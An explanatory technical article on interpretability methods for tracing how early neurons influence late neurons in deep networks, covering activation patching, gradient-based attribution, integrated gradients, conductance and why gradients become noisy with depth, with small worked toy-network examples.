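# Tracing the influence of early neurons on late neurons in deep networks, and when attribution gives no usable signal

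## What does it mean for an early neuron to influence a late one?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, applies a simple nonlinear function to it and passes on the result, which is its activation. Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributed to some quantity in the network. This is usually the output, such as the score of the word a language model predicts next, but it can also be the activation of a single neuron deep in the network. The task is then to trace this late neuron's activation back to the early neurons that drove it.

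Interpretability researchers try to explain what trained networks compute internally. They want to trace the influence of early neurons on late ones because this would show how a model reached an answer, but in deep networks the traces are often useless. To tell whether a trace has failed, researchers need a definition of influence that doesn't depend on the tracing method. They usually define it by how much the late neuron's activation changes when they change the early neuron's activation and rerun the rest of the network.

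### Neurons and the residual stream

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the work of layer *i* as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

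Here r is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The term a is the output of attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between token positions. The term m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that works on each position separately.

Each layer adds to the sum rather than overwriting it, so an early neuron's contribution stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. The early neuron can therefore influence a late neuron at the same position directly, or by many routes through the layers in between. It can influence a late neuron at another position only through attention, and in standard language models that position must come later in the text.

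The neurons are inside the MLP. In older designs, each one is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most recent language models use a gated MLP, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. The first, the gate value, is a weighted sum passed through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second, the up value, is another weighted sum with no nonlinear function applied. The activation can be near zero because either number is near zero. A final matrix, the down-projection, then combines the activations of all the neurons in the block into the MLP output.

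Here, a neuron is one coordinate of the input to the down-projection. Arora and colleagues and Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, define it this way. Other work uses the word differently. The interventions in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) act on the gate value alone, and some older studies call any coordinate of a layer's hidden state a neuron. A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, and most tracing work treats the same neuron at two positions as two nodes.

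### Changing one neuron and watching another

The standard experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. Then comes a run on the Colosseum prompt, during which the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the model now leans towards "Paris", the overwritten unit had something to do with the landmark. Usually the measured quantity is a score at the output, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activation of a key neuron can take its place. With a late neuron *t* as the target and an early neuron *s* as the source, the effect on input *x* is

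effect = t(x | do(s ← s′)) − t(x)

The "do" comes from the theory of causation and means that the experimenter sets *s* to *s′*, whatever the network would have computed there. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a node's effect in the same way, with a loss at the output as the target.

The formula leaves *s′* open, and a lot hangs on it. A toy network with three neurons is enough to show this. Let *a* be the early neuron, and let the middle and late neurons be

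m = ReLU(2a − 1)

z = 3m − 5a + 6

Suppose that *a* equals 1 on the input of interest, so *m* is 1 and *z* is 4. Suppose also that *a* averages 0.5 over a dataset and equals 2 on some other input.

| Value put in place of a = 1 | m | z | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | +2 |
| Dataset mean, 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the other input, 2 | 3 | 5 | +1 |

All three rows describe the same neuron on the same input, yet their values differ even in sign. All three are correct, because each compares the network's actual state with a different alternative.

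Zero replacement is the simplest method to run but the hardest to defend, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Mean replacement, and replacement with the value from another input, keep the network closer to activations it normally produces, but they remove less information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. A counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in a single respect, removes even less. For example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre will not reveal neurons that respond only to the sentence being in English.

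Yavuz's experiments show that zeroing neurons can affect a real model much more than giving them the values they take on other inputs. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons whose zeroing hurt the correct answer most. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on these neurons being on, but there was no evidence that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. Yavuz measured effects on the output, but a late neuron can also depend on an early one that behaves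 like a constant.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that overwriting a component can also do harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component with the constant that damages the model's predictions least, which they found by optimization. On a task about people's names in the small language model GPT-2, the damage under this constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zero replacement, 33.0% of the damage under the mean, and 17.7% of the damage under random values from other inputs. Since the best constant carries no information about the input either, Li and Janson attribute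 all the extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing.

That is a strong reason to distrust large effects from zeroing. But the figures are for the effects of attention heads and whole MLP blocks on the output, so they do not transfer directly to pairs of neurons. The best constant also depends on the whole task, so it is a less natural choice for studying what happened on one input.

### The same neuron on another input

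Influence also depends on the input. In the toy network, raising *a* from 0 to 1 lowers *z* by 2, but raising it from 1 to 2 increases *z* by 1. Yavuz found something similar at the output of Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step, which here is who the main character is (Simba). In 10 of 11 cases the model came to prefer the first-step answer. The margin by which it had preferred the correct answer fell by a median of 1.52 times its original size. When Yavuz patched the neurons chosen for one question in the same way on a different question, the median drop was only 0.18. So "this neuron influences that one" is a claim about particular inputs, and a trace from one prompt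 is little guide to influence on another.

The effect of changing a neuron also depends on the state of the other neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a unit C that is on if either A or B is on. When both are on, switching off either one changes nothing because the other keeps C on, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither influences C. Switching one on when both are off reveals the connection. If C instead needs both A and B, switching off either one when both are on turns C off, but switching on only one when both are off has no effect. An effect of zero from a single intervention is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance than it seems, even when the effect is measured exactly.

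### Direct, indirect and total effects

When *a* goes from 0 to 1 in the toy network, *z* falls from 6 to 4. This change of −2 is the total effect over all routes, and it combines two larger changes that partly cancel. If *a* changes to 1 while *m* is held at 0, *z* drops to 1, so the direct effect is −5. If *a* stays at 0 while *m* is set to 1, the value it would take if *a* were 1, *z* rises to 9, so the indirect effect is +3. A researcher who measures only the total effect (modestly negative) or only the direct effect (strongly negative) would miss the positive influence through *m*.

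These definitions come from work on causation outside machine learning. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if patients didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

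In the toy network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, −5 + 3 = −2, because *z* is a weighted sum of *a* and *m*. Pearl shows that this holds in linear systems but not in general. Late neurons in real networks apply a nonlinearity, which can break the sum. If we drop the 6 and apply a ReLU, so that z = ReLU(3m − 5a), moving *a* from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 0, but the indirect effect is still +3. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, moving *a* back from 1 to 0 with *m* held at 1 raises *z* by 3, so the total is 3 − 3 = 0. The percentages of influence that pass through different routes therefore need not add up to 100.

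In practice, the direct and indirect effects sometimes add up to roughly the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports this for GPT-2 models and calls it surprising for a nonlinear model. The study changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts like "The nurse said that" and measured how the odds of "he" against "she" changed. Its terms can mislead, because the source is the word in the prompt and the "neurons", which are coordinates of the hidden state, are intermediate steps. What the paper calls the word's indirect effect through a neuron is the neuron's total effect on the output when the neuron is treated as the source.

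Ordinary patching measures total effects, since everything downstream of the patched neuron can change in response. To isolate a direct connection, researchers use path patching, which sends the changed value to one chosen target and the original value to everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two otherwise identical-looking cases: A affects C only through B, or A affects C directly and B merely amplifies or dampens the signal.

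### The cost of testing everything

If influence is defined by intervention, measuring it directly for every neuron requires a separate run of the network for each intervention. Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a hundred runs per second, covering that one prompt would take about ten months, and averaging over many prompts would multiply that time by the number of prompts.

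Patching is even less practical for pairs of neurons. One run shows an early neuron's total effect on every later neuron, if we record them all. But isolating the direct connections with path patching takes a run for each pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for an input, which still left up to 500,000 possible connections. Nearly all tracing therefore relies on estimates, mostly from gradients, which score all neurons in a few passes, and researchers reserve patching for checking a shortlist.

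### Four ways to get no usable signal

An estimate can go wrong in ways that leave nothing to work with, and four of them recur in the literature.

Scores can be near zero for neurons that have influence. Without its direct connection, the toy network computes *z* = 3*m* + 6. At *a* = 0 the middle neuron is on the flat part of ReLU, so a score based on the local slope is exactly zero, although moving *a* to 1 would raise *z* by 3.

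Attribution scores can be spread across too many units to single any out. When Arora and colleagues traced the output of Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task, they needed about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as neurons.

Scores can also be clear and concentrated but uncorrelated with the effects of interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model: each layer's direct contribution to the output, and the change in the output after replacing that layer's activations. The two agreed poorly in most layers, partly because later layers compensated for the replacement.

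Finally, scores can be insensitive to the target. For example, a method might rank early neurons the same way for a late neuron that responds to French text and for one that responds to digits. Some of the neurons ranked highly may well be influential, but the ranking gives no information specific to either late neuron.

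## How do gradient methods trace that influence?

The gradient ∂t/∂s is the rate at which a late neuron *t* changes when an early neuron *s* changes very slightly and everything between them responds as usual. Training a network relies on gradients, so standard software computes them quickly. Gradient methods use this rate to estimate how much patching *s* would change *t*.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

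The chain rule of calculus says how to combine the rates of individual connections. Along a single path from one neuron to another, the rates multiply. Where several paths join the same two neurons, the products add. In the toy network at *a* = 1, the path from *a* through *m* to *z* has three factors: the weight 2 into *m*, the slope of ReLU (1, because *m* is on) and the weight 3 out of *m*. Their product is 6. The direct path has a rate of −5, so

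∂z/∂a = 6 − 5 = +1

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule for networks built from weighted sums and nonlinear functions:

∂t/∂s = sum over all paths from s to t of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes)

A neuron on the flat part of its ReLU has a slope of zero, so paths through it contribute nothing to the gradient. Gated MLPs and attention also multiply activations together, and the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the current value of the other. For example, when a neuron's gate value is near zero, almost no gradient passes through its up value.

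A deep network has far too many paths to list. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count about 10²⁸ in a network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, finds the sum over all paths without listing them. It starts at the target with a rate of 1 and works towards the input one layer at a time, reusing the rates it has already found for later neurons. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Each pass gives the gradient of one target with respect to every earlier neuron, so a second late neuron needs a second pass.

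The sum can be small even when the paths make large contributions, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Liu and colleagues examined a neuron in the first hidden layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the output score for "3". They computed the contributions of all 16,384 paths leading from it through the next two layers. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the digits 8 and 9, where the neuron had a large net effect, but for the 3 they nearly cancelled.

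### From a slope to a score

A slope is not yet a contribution. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts someone's capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger slope. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000. The simplest attribution score therefore multiplies the slope by the activation:

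activation × gradient = s · ∂t/∂s

If *t* depended on *s* linearly, this would be exactly what *s* adds to *t* compared with *s* = 0. Scoring every source for one target takes one forward and one backward pass.

Attribution patching compares *s* with its value *s′* on another input instead of with zero:

estimated effect of patching = (s′ − s) · ∂t/∂s

The gradient comes from the run that would receive the patch. Nanda developed the method for language models, and Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying approximation to work from 2016 and 2017. The approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it follows the tangent line from the current activation to the new one. Two forward passes, one per input, and one backward pass give estimates for all sources. Nanda estimates that patching every attention head at every position would take 30,000 times as much compute for a 100-token prompt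 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The model has 307,200 neurons per position, so the same arithmetic gives a factor of nearly 8 million for neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the formula to connections between components, using the same three passes.

Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer add up, so the score of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because an early neuron's score already includes its influence through later neurons.

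Nanda compared the estimated effects on the output with those from real patching in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The estimates were good for attention heads and for most layers' outputs, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. Replacing a single neuron's activation is a much smaller one, which favours the method here. Nanda still recommends it only for finding candidates to patch.

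### Where the tangent line goes wrong

In the toy network at *a* = 1, activation × gradient gives 1 × 1 = +1. The true effect of having *a* at 1 instead of 0 is −2, so the score has the wrong size and the wrong sign.

The slope of +1 is correct at *a* = 1 but not all the way down to *a* = 0. Below *a* = 0.5 the middle neuron is off, so only the direct path remains, with its slope of −5. Extending the tangent line to *a* = 0 assumes that *m* falls to −1, but ReLU stops it at 0. That difference of 1 in *m*, multiplied by the weight 3, accounts for the whole error of 3.

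Attribution patching makes the same mistake, but only when the replacement value is on the other side of the kink:

| Value put in place of a = 1 | Estimated change in z | Actual change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +2 |
| Dataset mean, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the other input, 2 | +1 | +1 |

The signs in the first row are reversed from those above because the table shows the effect of removing *a*, not of having it. If *m* were ReLU(2*a*), without the −1, the kink would be at zero and all three estimates would be exact. So the error depends on where the neuron's threshold is relative to the two activations being compared. No measurement at *a* = 1 can reveal the error, because the function is linear around that point. Taking the gradient at *a* = 0 doesn't help either, because it predicts a change of −5, which is only the direct effect.

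Smooth activation functions curve gradually where ReLU has a kink. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that in models with smooth functions, the error comes mostly from the curvature at the starting point. A few components can account for most of the error, as in the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), where four components accounted for 80% of it.

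### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it to score the inputs of a network. They were responding to cases like f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As *x* goes from 0 to 2, this function rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from *x* = 1 onwards, so the gradient at *x* = 2 gives *x* no credit at all. For an input *x*, a baseline *x′* and a network output *F*, their score for input *i* is

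IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. In the toy network with a baseline of *a* = 0, the slope is −5 over the first half of the line and +1 over the second. The average slope is −2, and multiplying it by the change in *a*, which is 1, gives the true effect of −2.

The same averaging works for each path separately. The direct path has a slope of −5 throughout. The path through *m* has a slope of 0 over the first half and 6 over the second, which averages to +3. These two averages are the direct and indirect effects of *a*. Liu and colleagues define a path's contribution this way, and summing the contributions of all paths that start at one input gives that input's integrated gradients attribution.

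In practice, software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 gradient computations, while Arora and colleagues used 10 for their language models. Too few points can bring the error back. With five evenly spaced points ending at *a* = 1, the toy network's score is −1.4 instead of −2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end. For smooth functions, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes another option in its comparisons, sampling points on the line at random, which gives the same result on average.

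| Method | Passes needed to score all sources for one target |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per source |
| Activation × gradient | One forward, one backward |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, n steps | About n forward, n backward |

### What conservation guarantees

The scores from integrated gradients add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. This property is called conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness and treat it as an axiom that any good attribution method should satisfy. It holds because the change in *F* on each small step along the line is the sum over all inputs of slope times step, and these changes add up to the total change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the same argument works for any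 reasonably smooth path between the same endpoints.

Conservation prevents every score from being zero when the target changes. If only one input differs from the baseline, it also makes that input's score exact, which is why the score in the toy network was right. When several inputs differ, it fixes the total of their scores but not how to divide it among them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

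Patching gives a third answer, an effect of 1 for each input, because setting either one back to 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. So x₂ is clearly influential, even though its integrated-gradients score is zero. The two effects add up to 2, although the output changed by only 1. When sources interact like this, no set of scores can both match the individual patches and satisfy conservation. Ancona and colleagues show that averaging the slope while only one input moves gives exactly the effect of removing that input, but this method gives up conservation.

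The original case for integrated gradients included the claim that only methods that integrate gradients along a path meet a certain list of axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this was false. The claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the output never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives several sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method. These results depend on accepting the axioms and are not evidence that the scores match the effects of interventions.

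### Integrated gradients for hidden neurons

A hidden neuron is harder to score than an input because the experimenter doesn't choose its value directly. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which measures how much of the inputs' integrated-gradients attribution flows through the neuron *s*:

Cond(s) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂s) · (∂s/∂xᵢ) dα

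Computing this directly requires the gradient of every hidden neuron with respect to every input. It scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs is just the rate at which *s* itself changes along the line. Conductance therefore equals

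∫₀¹ (∂F/∂s) · (ds/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (slope of F with respect to s at step k) × (change in s during step k)

It is enough to record the neuron's activation at each step, so the cost falls to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

Conductance satisfies conservation, meaning that in a simple layered network, the scores of all neurons in one layer add up to the change in the output. This is not true of activation × gradient, as *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) also notes. Conductance scores also add up this way for any set of units that together intercept every path from the input to the target. The MLP neurons of one transformer layer don't intercept every path, because the residual stream carries information past them, so the sum must include the residual stream's share.

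In integrated gradients, each input moves steadily from its baseline to its actual value, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a hidden neuron's activation may rise and then fall. If the activation ends at its baseline value, patching in that value would change nothing. The neuron can still have a nonzero conductance if the output's gradient with respect to its activation was different on the way up and on the way down.

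Recent work on language models mostly uses two other variants, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs and IG-activations. IG-inputs, also known as EAP-IG, moves the inputs along the line as conductance does, but it averages the slopes before multiplying by the neuron's total change, as if the neuron's activation had changed at a constant rate. IG-activations keeps the input fixed and varies the neuron's activation, while everything that does not depend on that neuron stays at its actual value.

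A second toy network shows the difference. Here *m* is still ReLU(2*a* − 1), *a* is the input, and the late neuron is *t* = ReLU(*m* + *a* − 1). As *a* goes from 0 to 1, both *m* and *t* go from 0 to 1, but *t* turns on only when *a* passes 2/3. The direct connection from *a* to *t* stands in for the residual stream.

| Method | Score of m | Score of the direct connection | Sum (actual change in t is 1) |
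|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The slope of *t* with respect to *m* is 0 until *a* reaches 2/3 and 1 after that. Conductance counts the part of *m*'s rise that happens while the slope is 1, which is 2/3. IG-inputs multiplies the average slope, 1/3, by *m*'s total rise of 1, so it gives full weight to slopes from the first half of the line, where *m* doesn't change. For IG-activations, *a* stays at 1, so *t* equals *m* and the slope is 1 throughout. Its score of 1 equals the effect of patching *m* to zero. Only conductance satisfies conservation here.

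IG-activations matches patching in this way only if it changes one neuron at a time, which takes several passes per neuron, more than patching itself needs. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten intermediate values and a number of passes that does not grow with the number of units, so it has to change many units together. When a whole layer changes together, the scores add up to the effect of patching the layer, but they may not match the effects of patching each neuron separately.

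Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue for returning to conductance. They prove that when the target is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives a larger absolute score to the branch that changes the target more when patched, whereas IG-inputs may not. They also tested both methods on connections between components in GPT-2 and Pythia models, with the output as the target. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts per task and checked whether each method selected the same connections every time. Conductance was at least as consistent as IG-inputs, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well.

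Methods with better theoretical properties have not always agreed better with interventions. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image, in an image classifier. The drop in the output score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation × gradient. They argue that switching off filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours the simpler score. Conductance did better in another of their tests, where classifiers that used only the five top-scoring filters were 69% accurate with conductance and 57% with activation × gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues reset groups of neurons in a digit classifier to their baseline values and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In one layer, the average error was 457.9 for ten-step conductance and 457.3 for a single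 gradient times the change in activation. They warn against expecting such a close match elsewhere, because a single gradient fails when a neuron's effect has levelled off. Averaging over more points also does not fix gradients that become noisy with depth.

### Making a late neuron the target

Most of these experiments explain the output, but none of the formulas requires it. To trace a late neuron, the researcher starts the backward pass at that neuron's activation instead of at the output score. With a baseline of zero, Arora and colleagues write the integrated-gradients score for a source *s* and a target *t* as

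score(s → t) = s × ∫₀¹ ∂t(x | do(s ← αs))/∂s dα

The single-gradient version is s · ∂t/∂s, where the gradient can be a modified one from relevance propagation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to divide a neuron's activation among the prompt's tokens.

Each late neuron needs its own backward pass. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that a full set of connections takes one pass per source or per target, and computes them only for units that already scored highly for the output. This shortlist can leave out early neurons that influence the late neuron but have little net effect on the output.

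The researcher also has to choose between direct and total effects. An ordinary gradient estimates the total effect. Arora and colleagues isolate the direct effect by blocking the gradient at the MLPs between source and target, while leaving the residual stream and attention open. In the first toy network at *a* = 1, blocking the gradient at *m* changes the score of *a* from +1 to −5. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that neither option is neutral when scoring neurons by their effect on the output. Blocking the gradient underweights neurons that act through later MLPs, while leaving it open can credit an early neuron and a later one for the same effect.

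Scores for different late neurons are hard to compare, since one neuron may typically have an activation of 0.1 and another of 10. Arora and colleagues therefore convert them into what they call attribution flow:

flow(s → t) = score(s → t) / t × score(t → output)

The first part is the share of the late neuron's activation that comes from *s*, and the second is the late neuron's score for the output. Suppose the output in the first toy network is 2*z*. At *a* = 1, *z* is 4 and its score for the output is 8. The integrated-gradients score of *a* for *z* is −2, so the flow is −2/4 × 8 = −4. Dividing by *t* also corrects the sign when *t* is negative, because a neuron with a negative activation can still raise the output.

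With activation × gradient, the *t* cancels and the flow becomes s · (∂t/∂s) · (∂output/∂t). This is the part of the early neuron's output score that passes through the late neuron. Flow therefore measures influence on the output, even though it describes a connection between two neurons. If the late neuron has no effect on the output, the flow is zero even when the early neuron fully controls it. To explain the late neuron itself, the researcher needs the score before this conversion.

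## Why do gradients become noisy as networks get deeper?

Researchers call gradients noisy when they change erratically from one input to a nearly identical one. Running the same backward pass twice on the same input still gives exactly the same gradient. A noisy gradient is accurate at the point where it was computed but a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. This matters for attribution because patching changes a neuron's activation by a finite amount.

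### One factor per layer

A layer's Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each of its outputs changes with each of its inputs. Let h₀ be the layer that contains the early neuron *s*, and let h_L be the layer that the late neuron *t* reads from. The chain rule gives

∂t/∂h₀ = ∂t/∂h_L × J_L × … × J₂ × J₁

The derivative ∂t/∂s is one entry of the matrix product. Multiplying out the matrices gives the sum over paths again. In a transformer, each factor is the identity matrix, which passes the residual stream on unchanged, plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds to the stream.

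Long products tend to shrink or grow. If each layer contributes a single number, fifty factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005, and fifty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117. These effects, called vanishing and exploding gradients, do less harm to attribution than to training. If all the gradients at one layer shrink by the same factor, the ranking of that layer's neurons stays the same, although comparisons between layers become harder. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) assumes that in language models the gradient of the loss shrinks at least geometrically towards the early layers, and reports measurements that support the trend.

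Gradients can also keep a normal size and still be useless. Take a chain of layers that each fold a number in half:

f₁ = |x − 1/2|, f₂ = |f₁ − 1/4|, f₃ = |f₂ − 1/8|, and so on

Each layer computes an absolute value, which takes only two ReLU neurons. Its slope is always +1 or −1, so the gradient through all the layers is also +1 or −1 and never vanishes or explodes. But after ten layers, the slope changes sign 1,023 times between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The output is the same at both ends, yet the tangent line at *x* = 0 predicts a change of −1, and the tangent line about a thousandth further along has the opposite slope.

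### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that something similar happens in deep networks with random weights. Careful initialization and normalization had largely solved vanishing and exploding gradients by then, but Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to know why very deep networks still trained much better with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it as the residual stream does.

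One experiment measured the gradient of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Each network had one input number, one output number and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, where each value is unrelated to its neighbours. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell in between.

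A path contributes to the gradient only if all its neurons are on, in which case the path itself is said to be on. When the weights are random, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Half the neurons that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the fraction of one input's paths that are also on for the other halves with each layer. After *L* layers, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ.

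A skip connection adds a route that is always on. This route contributes 1 to the variance of the gradient and 1 to the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, while the route through the neurons contributes 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.5/2 = 3/4, so the correlation still decays exponentially with depth, but more slowly than without skip connections, where the factor is ½.

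The slow loss of correlation that made the paper well known also depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. In a network with skip connections, the running sum grows with depth, so each normalised layer adds less relative to what is already there. In a network of L layers, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β is a constant that scales down each layer's addition.

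| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers | At 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.0000000000000009 |
| Skip connections only | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.0000006 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.16 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | roughly 10/√L | 0.82 |

The approximate formula gives only the trend for large *L*. At β = 0.1 and 50 layers it gives 1.41, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the last two rows use the exact products from the paper's appendix.

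The rate for plain networks has a condition too, because the assumption of a quarter fits them only when they use batch normalisation. Without it, more and more neurons respond the same way to both inputs as depth increases, and by layer 50 most are either always on or always off. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on small photographs. At 50 layers, the similarities between the gradients for different photographs had disappeared in the plain network but were still visible in the one with skip connections.

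In these formulas, *L* is the number of layers between the neuron and the output. Paths are counted the same way when the target is a late neuron, so the distance between the two neurons matters, not the depth of the whole network. In a very deep model, a trace across three layers may work even if a trace across thirty does not.

### From random networks to language models

Transformers have both skip connections and normalisation, so the theory gives no reason to expect the near-total loss of correlation seen in plain networks. But no row in the table describes a transformer. The analysis leaves out attention and gated neurons, and language models normalise each token's vector separately instead of normalising across a batch. The analysis also covers only random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Their result shows how depth can make gradients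 noisy, but the size of the effect in a trained language model has to be measured.

Recent measurements are mostly indirect. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) comes closest to a direct one. It set three attention heads to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99 and computed the gradient at each. The gradients rose, fell and even changed sign on individual examples, but changed steadily in one direction when accumulated over many examples. The study did not test whether this erratic behaviour in a trained model gets worse with depth.

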